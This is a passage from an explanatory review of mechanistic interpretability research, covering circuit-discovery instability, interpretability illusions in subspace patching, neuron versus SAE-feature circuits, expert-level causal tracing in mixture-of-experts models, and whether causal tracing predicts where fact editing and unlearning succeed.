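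The transfer test could also easily miss a small own-band advantage. Its chance of detecting one reaches 80% only at 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The estimates of edge overlap are imprecise too, because each condition had only three runs. The researchers recommend at least five runs for models with a billion or more parameters, but the 75 circuits had already taken about 736 hours of GPU time.

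A repeat of the main analysis on subject-verb agreement used another 75 circuits. Edges from one band again transferred well, at 94 to 99% across the three bands that could be matched for word length. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the direction of better transfer reversed in four of the five models. The size difference and the original direction of better transfer therefore seem specific to the copying task, while in both tasks circuits with different edges functioned similarly.

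The study covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one way of varying the input. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, the transfer test would count it as shared. The researchers did not look for specialization among features inside a component or extract circuits from prompts that contained worked examples.

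### Counting every circuit in a small network

ACDC returns one circuit per run, so it can't show how many others would have passed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran each possible subnetwork without the remaining neurons and connections.

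Eighty-five subnetworks computed XOR perfectly. The researchers looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

These counts may overstate how many distinct explanations there are, because a subnetwork that works may still work with a superfluous neuron added, and the enumeration counts both versions. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different account. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates,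 so part of the multiplicity may come from spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also do far more, so it is hard to guess whether they would have more or fewer explanations.

They also trained a somewhat bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so if the full network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

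Hadad and colleagues use a six-component example to show why pruning one component at a time is inconclusive. The network combines its components by XOR and always outputs the second input, x₂.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ |
| v2, v3 | x₁ |
| v4, v5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v6 | 0 |

Component v1 does the whole task. A search that removes one component at a time deletes v6 and then stops with five components left, because removing any one of them changes the output. It keeps v2 through v5 even though v2 and v3 cancel each other, as do v4 and v5. Together, v2 and v4 also compute x₂, and both are needed. This circuit shares no components with the one consisting of v1.

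Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In the weakest sense, the circuit has at least one component it cannot work without. In a stronger sense, removing any single component breaks the circuit, as in the set of five. In a still stronger sense, no smaller circuit inside it works, as with v2 and v4. In the strongest sense, no smaller circuit works anywhere in the network, and only v1 meets that standard here. A single pass of greedy pruning, the procedure ACDC is based on, guarantees only the weakest kind of minimality.

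### Unstable measurements or interchangeable circuits

A search may return different circuits for the same behaviour for two reasons. The model may have one mechanism that the search measures inaccurately, because noise in the data, the choice of threshold and the order of pruning add some edges and leave out others. Or many subgraphs may be able to produce the behaviour, so the search must pick one more or less arbitrarily.

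*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contains evidence for the first view. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs on the same band, and 87 to 93% of the edges specific to one condition appeared in only one of the three runs. Most of these edges also fell outside the cutoff in a ranking by a separate measure of importance, as one would expect if small fluctuations determined whether they were kept. The paper cites a second study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that gradient-based importance scores vary strongly between inputs. It also cites work by Shi and colleagues (2024) as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

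Noise isn't the whole explanation, though, because it should often make the unstable circuits perform badly, and they don't. Circuits from separate runs on the same band did as well on each other's test data as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The enumeration by Méloux and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it involves no search that could go wrong. Someone who holds the first view can reply that the criterion is then at fault, since reproducing the output may be too easy a test and a stricter one might leave fewer circuits.

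Circuits can be interchangeable without the model containing independent backup mechanisms. Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so no other complete circuit remained to do the task. The circuits seem to be variations around a shared core, unlike the two separate solutions in the XOR example. The researchers say their evidence supports both unstable extraction and non-unique circuits, but does not establish whether the model has several independent pathways. Targeted ablation of several circuits might settle that.

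The two views lead to different practices. If instability is noise, researchers should run the search several times and keep the edges that recur. On the copying task, a majority vote over the three runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. If the circuits are interchangeable, more runs will not identify a single true circuit, and researchers can attribute the behaviour only to what the working circuits have in common. This limit matters a good deal to someone who wants to say that the model uses one particular connection, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

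Heads that attend to the previous token are overrepresented among the components that the copying circuits share across all conditions, as are induction heads in the three largest models. In Pythia-1.4B, the shared components include all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer, as induction heads should. For this task, the claim that these heads do the copying holds across conditions, even though many of the connections that ACDC selects change from one run to the next.

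## Neurons, directions and features inside a component

A single head or MLP layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so patching its whole output may mix their effects. Researchers can separate them by patching only part of an activation. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, whose values it combines into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. An experimenter can replace the value of one neuron, or the part of the activation that lies along a direction spanning many neurons. There are infinitely many possible directions, so the result also depends on how the researcher chose one.

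### How to patch part of an activation

Patching a neuron replaces one number and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Each neuron adds its value times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the patch changes the MLP's output only along that vector.

To patch a direction, the researcher picks a vector v of length 1 and measures how far each run's activation extends along it. If p_A and p_B are these lengths in runs A and B, patching from A into B gives:

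patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B) × v

The part of the activation orthogonal to v keeps its value from run B. Patching a single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. To patch a feature, the researcher changes its value and converts the result back into an activation. Because the SAE reproduces the activation imperfectly, the researcher must also add back the part it misses, or the patch will change that too.

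A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a single MLP with many smaller MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their outputs. A researcher can replace one expert's term in this sum while holding the other terms and the routing fixed.

### A direction with an effect that its neurons lack

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a very small network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to show how patching a direction can mislead. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The second value is always 0, so the output is x. The first value varies with the input but has no connection to the output.

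Suppose a researcher patches from x = 1 into x = −1 along an equal mix of the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0) / √2. The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 onto v. These differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1, 0).

| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First value | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second value | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First and second values | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
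| Third value | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Patching the mix of the first and second values flips the output just as patching the third does, even though the network uses only the third. The patch takes a difference between the inputs from the first value and adds part of it to the second, giving the second a value it never has on a real input. Makelov and colleagues call the first value disconnected, the second dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

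The larger patch replaces both values completely, so it includes this direction, but it has no effect. One could also describe this as cancellation. Patching along (1, −1, 0) / √2 moves the output from −1 to −3, so the two directions have effects of +2 and −2, which add up to zero. The outputs alone do not determine whether the first two values contain no mechanism or two opposite ones.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

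This can easily happen in MLP layers. GPT-2 small's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer, or three-quarters, have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP takes its input from the stream, so some disconnected direction will tend to differ between the prompts. Its output weights can write in almost any direction, so some dormant direction can usually change the answer.

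They tested this on IOI by swapping the two names in the first clause, which changes the position signal that the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass to the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10. To find directions that carry this signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method, by Geiger and colleagues, adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the hidden layer of that layer's MLP, which contributes little to the circuit.

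The swap leaves the right answer unchanged, so the table gives the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed, rather than the normalized effect. Above 100%, the wrong name has a higher logit on average than the right one.

| Patched at the final token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
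| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole hidden layer slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part is removed, even though that part has no effect on its own. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so the researchers counted a direction as connected if it affects the queries of the three Name Movers. Patching even this direction has a larger effect than patching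 the whole residual stream, probably because DAS searched for the direction with the largest effect.

The test prompts used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting does not explain the MLP result. More tellingly, when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

They found a similar pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For a pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they used DAS to find single directions in the MLPs that changed one answer into the other. Patching the whole hidden layer or only the connected part of the direction had a negligible effect. They also built one-direction interventions that imitate a method for editing facts. On a scale where 1 means the model gives the new answer a probability of 1, removing the disconnected part reduced every score to below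 0.001.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first object that directions everyone accepts would fail the test. In the three-value network, the output depends only on the activation's projection onto (0, 2, 1). The direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), therefore has a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the connected part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so the network's real mechanism would count as illusory under the test.

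The 20% figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect, contrary to the expectation in a footnote in the reply that rescaling would make the result worse. But with or without rescaling, the test cannot tell the real mechanism from the misleading mix in this network. With rescaling, the mix also passes, because its connected part points the same way. Without it, the mix keeps 40% of its effect, more than the real mechanism does.

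Patching whole neurons distinguishes the misleading direction from the real one only if the neurons are the right units. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the real one. They reply that in a trained transformer this rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which appear to have different functions.

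Wu and colleagues also consider the IOI effect too weak to need explaining. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as finding nothing. They add that a model could lose half of its logit difference by going from a probability of 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing its answers. But the average logit difference in the experiment was much larger, at about 3.5, and losing 46.7% of that would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1.

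Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model give the other prompt's answer, so it may not work for other facts.

The two groups agree about where the position information is. Wu and colleagues found that patching one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped 70% of answers, while patching one in the MLP flipped 4%. The groups disagree about what the MLP direction represents. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real mechanisms that cancel, but think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP where their argument predicts such a direction. Wu and colleagues consider the direction a fact about the network's geometry that a good method should discover. On the question of which parts produce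 the behaviour on ordinary prompts, the random-weights result favours Makelov and colleagues, because a direction that appears in an untrained layer is poor evidence that the model learned to use that layer.

The reply also shows that patching a smaller unit can understate an effect. Patching one direction across all the heads of layer 8 flipped about 48% of answers, but patching a direction inside any single head flipped none. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, two of the S-Inhibition heads, together flipped less than 20%. Counting only flipped answers misses smaller effects, so the individual heads may still have an effect.

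### Following a direction to the neurons that read it

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking them by more than their effect on the output. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, do this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that ask for the larger of two numbers. When they patched activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3, so the patch had transferred the position of the larger number but not the number itself.

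The researchers found one direction for each of the two numbers in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream at the second number's token. Patching both directions had nearly the same effect as patching the plane they span, and patching the plane did about as well as patching the whole stream after that layer. The effect fell considerably when they patched the plane but froze 12 neurons in the next two MLPs at their unpatched values. These neurons also compare numbers on ordinary prompts, so the patch seems to work through the model's normal route rather than through a dormant direction.

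### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A direction is a fairly simple unit because finding it only requires rotating the coordinates of an activation. Information might instead lie along a curve or in a more complicated pattern. Researchers can allow for this with an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation in new coordinates. They patch some of the new coordinates, reverse the map, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The percentage of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

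Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, some map achieves a perfect score for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
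4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the correct value of the algorithm's variable and then select an activation that leads to the required output, so the map itself performs the algorithm, with the network providing only a way to look up the input.

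The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. On IOI, maps built from an eight-layer reversible network scored close to 100% on Pythia-410M at every stage of the model's training, including before it began, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps also fitted the algorithm to Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

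Flexible maps can also erase a difference between layers. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of inputs are both matching or both mismatched, rotations scored much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, every layer scored nearly perfectly, so the experiment no longer singled out any layer.

Restricting the maps to rotations makes the test somewhat more informative. On Pythia-410M, rotations approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. But the restriction assumes that the model stores information along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored differently. They see no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. Researchers can at least report scores for maps of several complexities and repeat the search on an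 untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the result is little evidence of what the model learned. Straight directions also need such controls, as the misleading ones in GPT-2 show.

### Circuits made of neurons or features

Patching neurons doesn't require searching for a direction, but many researchers have thought that individual neurons mix too many concepts to be useful. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these concepts into features. If they succeed, a circuit of SAE features should need fewer units than a circuit of neurons.

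Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B on four versions of subject-verb agreement, such as "The parents" followed by "are". They scored every unit on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and replaced the rest with averages on 40 new pairs. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else.

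Part of the earlier gap arose because previous comparisons treated the numbers an MLP adds to the residual stream as its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden values instead, they found circuits about 100 times smaller with the same performance. They suggest this is because the MLP applies its non-linear function to each hidden value separately, which encourages concepts to align with individual neurons, whereas nothing similar favours the individual coordinates of the output.

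SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits when the researchers estimated each unit's importance with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over ten steps between the two prompts. RelP, which needs one backward pass through a linearized version of the model, selected better neurons. About 200 of them were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, and the gap with SAE features closed. The features' apparent advantage therefore came partly from how the researchers ranked the units.

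The number of neurons in a circuit doesn't show how they are connected, so a circuit of only 200 neurons may still have many connections. When the researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour.

The researchers also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the top answer for five of the six groups. Over 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch most answers from the capital to the state. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, the six groups may not be representative of the rest of the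 circuit.

### How cleanly neurons separate concepts

Later in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are cleaner than the field had believed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata wrote in October, counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

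*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic post by Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), examines what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

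A neuron with a clear meaning may still have a small effect when patched. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Patching them one at a time would therefore have the same problem as patching redundant heads.

The number of neurons a model needs also depends on its size. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse units of computation. In one mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token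 fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Clean neurons make each result easier to interpret, but a larger model may need many more of them.

### Splitting a layer into experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can split a layer-level result by expert, a division already built into the architecture. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual recall in two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of 128 experts in a layer, while Mixtral-8x7B sends it to 2 of 8.

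They added noise to the subject's tokens, restored clean outputs at the final token, and measured the rise in the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. For each model, they used 128 facts for discovery and another 128 for validation. On the discovery facts, they chose the layer whose restoration helped most, then the expert in that layer with the highest average effect among those active for at least 64 of the facts. The 64-fact minimum excludes experts whose high average comes from only one or two facts.

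They measured an expert's contribution as the difference between the layer's output with and without it, keeping the routing fixed. They then subtracted the expert's contribution in the noised run from its contribution in the clean run and added the result to the layer's noised output. On the validation facts, they compared the chosen expert with the other experts active in the same layer on the same prompt.

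| Validation result | Qwen3, layer 44, expert 69 | Mixtral, layer 19, expert 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the whole layer's output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert minus other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |
| 95% interval for that difference | 0.276 to 0.533 | −0.284 to −0.072 |

In Qwen3, the expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. It kept an advantage of 0.188 when the researchers gave all the patches equal size, so patch size alone does not explain the result. The effect also depends on the fact being tested, since inserting the expert's contribution from a different fact changed the logit difference by −0.032. Other experts also matter, since this one had an average rank of 2.90 among the active experts and restoring it never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

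In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active experts, but the pair the router selected did better than random pairs from the same layer, by 0.303 on average. The layer-level result therefore holds in both models, though in Mixtral it supports a claim only about the selected pair. The pattern was the same on a larger set of 512 facts per model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's many small experts may allow narrower roles, but the two models also differ in training data and much else, so comparing them cannot test this. The experiment also kept the routing fixed, so it does not measure what would happen if an expert were missing and the router could send the token elsewhere.

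### Units the network provides and units a search finds

Finer units give more precise attribution when the researcher takes them from the architecture and compares them with others of the same kind. The Qwen3 result is more informative than the layer-level result, and the failure in Mixtral is just as informative, because the same procedure could have produced a positive result. Neurons also have this advantage, but there are so many that researchers need a method to rank them, and the ranking can determine how small the circuit looks.

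Directions found by training on the output are riskier to rely on. Training selects them for their effect, so a large effect is weak evidence that the model normally uses them, and more flexible maps weaken that evidence further. SAE features fall in between because they are trained to reproduce activations rather than to change a particular answer. However, they leave part of the activation unexplained.

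A direction found by search is much more credible if patching the whole component has a similar effect, if the search fails on random weights, and if the effect passes through neurons that are active on ordinary prompts. The position direction in GPT-2's residual stream meets the first condition, and the number directions in Qwen2.5 meet the first and third. The direction in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP fails the first two. When patching a direction has an effect that patching its whole component lacks, researchers should treat the finer result as a hypothesis about a possible route through the network and rely on the coarser one for what the component normally contributes.

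## Whether localization predicts where editing works

The experiments so far change activations during a run and leave the model's weights as they are. Editing the weights provides a separate test of what patching finds. If patching shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should be the easiest way to change that fact. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit, and they took successful edits as support for their account of factual recall.

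### Rank-one editing

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the second matrix, W, of one MLP layer. It treats W as a table that returns a value for each key. The key k is the vector of hidden values inside the MLP, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. ROME takes the following steps to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris.

1. It computes a key for the subject, k\*, by averaging the MLP's hidden values at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts that put short random passages before the name.
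2. It uses gradient descent to find a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. It adds a matrix to W so that k\* returns v\*:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the uncentred covariance of the layer's keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is one column times one row. For any key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) × r, where r = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. This ratio is 1 for the subject's own key and near 0 for keys that have little in common with it, so the edit should leave most other facts unchanged.

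On a standard test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt is weak evidence that a method has found the right place.

### Tracing effect and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. For each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J, they took the normalized effect of restoring a window of five MLP outputs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of several layers between the first and the last, and computed a rewrite score:

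rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if facts were easiest to change where tracing locates them. In regressions on the scores from all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect, with a slope that could differ between layers, raised this to 94.8%.

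The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because nearly all the explained variance must come from the last layer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The published regression errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all the scores, which is too large to come from layers that all average above 96%. Edits at the last layer must therefore almost always fail, probably because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject's last token and there is no attention after that layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

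Because of this ceiling, scores at layer 6 also vary little for tracing to predict. But the negative result holds where scores vary more. For paraphrased prompts, layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Even small gains like this don't necessarily mean that editing works better where tracing effects are larger, because explained variance ignores the sign of a relationship. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and leaving similar subjects unchanged, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

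### Changing the patch and the edit

Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong edit to compare with causal tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other goals, each closer to tracing in some respect. Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noised. Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, and Fact Amplification raises it. Fact Forcing trains the model to give the true answer even when the subject is noised. This last goal has little practical use, but it has the same input and target as tracing.

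The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the regressions explained, for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

| Goal of the edit | ROME, layer only | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning, layer only | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
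| Fact Amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The gain of 3.2 percentage points for Fact Forcing is the largest for any combination of goal and editing method. The methods also included fine-tuning one layer and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. Matching the five edited layers to the five restored ones did not help.

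The researchers also tested removal instead of restoration by setting the subject's MLP outputs to zero in an ordinary run, and the correlations were again near zero. Windows of ten layers gave nearly the same results as windows of five. In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about two percentage points of explained variance. For the 74 facts with concentrated tracing effects, it raised explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%, so the widespread storage of most facts does not explain the result.

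The finding therefore holds for two directions of patching, two replacement values, two window widths and two models. But none of the variants restored single layers or corrupted a prompt by swapping in another subject. Swapping subjects nearly removed the middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL, so a tracing score based on swaps might rank the layers differently for each fact. It is not known whether that score would predict where editing works any better.

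### Why an edit can work where the fact is not stored

A restored activation may carry information that earlier layers supplied, and the best place to override that information may be yet another layer. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle" and a second adds nothing about the Space Needle's location. Tracing finds only the first layer, but editing the second to add 10 to the logit of "Paris" would also change the answer, without altering the stored fact. ROME searches for a value that works from whichever layer it edits, so it can compensate for a poor location. Even Fact Erasure doesn't require deletion, since another layer can suppress the true answer.

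Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Information about a fact builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer can apparently override what five or ten others have accumulated. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact. If that were true, edits should work about equally well across the middle of the model. Hase and colleagues find their own explanation puzzling, though, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a transformer.

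They still defend causal tracing as a description of where a model carries factual information during a forward pass. Tracing pointed to the MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better on average there than at other tokens. They see where a model carries a fact and where to edit it as different questions, so tracing's failure to predict where editing works does not refute the localization.

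A successful edit does not confirm a localization. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a chosen location. In their example, the usual evidence for localization looked strong, yet optimal edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a targeted change in behaviour after a local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

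### One layer for every fact

Even if tracing could pick the best layer for each fact, editing might improve only slightly. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of three models, using five datasets, and compared the fact's best layer with the single layer that did best on average. The difference was not statistically significant in five of the 15 comparisons and was small in most of the others. With GPT-2 XL on one dataset, for example, success was 100% with the best layer for each fact and 99.93% with one fixed layer.

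The gaps were largest on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts. In GPT-2 XL, editing success on WikiBio was 89.0% with the best layer for each fact, 82.6% with the best fixed layer, and 68.9% with a layer chosen by causal tracing. The layers where editing worked well were similar across datasets but differed between models.

Datta and colleagues also propose choosing the layer from gradients. For each layer, they take the dot product of the loss gradients for the old answer and the new one. In GPT-2 XL, the layer with the highest total dot product over a sample of facts gave an average overall score 1.94% higher than the layer chosen by tracing. Tracing itself did better than choosing layers at random. Averaged tracing results may therefore roughly indicate where a model is easy to edit, even though tracing a particular fact adds almost no information about where to edit that fact.

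### Tracing and editing in masked diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, June 2026) compares average tracing and editing curves in masked diffusion models. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using context on both sides. Park and Jo traced facts in two of them, LLaDA and Dream. In both, the MLP effect peaked at the subject's last token in early to middle layers, as it did in the ordinary language models used for comparison.

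They then applied MEMIT edits to successive four-layer windows in each model and correlated the edits' success with the tracing effect over the same layers. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept succeeding well past the layers where the tracing effect declined. Neighbouring edits share three of their four layers, so both correlations rest on fewer independent points than there are edits. Both also come from averages over different sets of facts, so the 0.98 does not conflict with the fact-by-fact results in GPT-J.

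Measurement error in tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream, because zeroing MLP outputs and a gradient-based score each produced layer rankings that correlated at 0.98 with tracing's. The best token position for editing can also differ from the one where tracing peaks. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller diffusion model, tracing peaked at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at its last token and 62% at its first.

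The strength of localization predicted editing success no better. Among facts the models predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's tracing peak was 18 to 57% as high as that of LLaMA-3, an ordinary model of the same size. Yet for one-token answers, edits succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA and 98% in LLaMA-3.

For answers four tokens long, success in LLaDA fell to 27%. Park and Jo had optimized each edit with the whole answer blank, but the model fills in a long answer in stages. Including partly filled answers in the optimization raised success to 73% without changing which layers were edited. A poor result at one location may therefore reflect how the researcher made the edit.

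### Overriding a fact and erasing it

Localization looks more useful when the goal is to remove knowledge so that it doesn't return. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing tends to select components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing those components may stop one kind of prompt from eliciting the fact while leaving it in the model. The researchers instead targeted the MLPs that look the fact up and write it into the residual stream.

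For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For other facts, they used path patching to find first the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLPs with the largest effect through those components. This method measures an MLP's effect through one stage of the mechanism instead of its total effect on the output.

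Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected components in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, keeping the number of trainable weights equal across most methods. They edited the sports of randomly chosen athletes, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to this format, beating the other methods by more than 40 percentage points. They then retrained the models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

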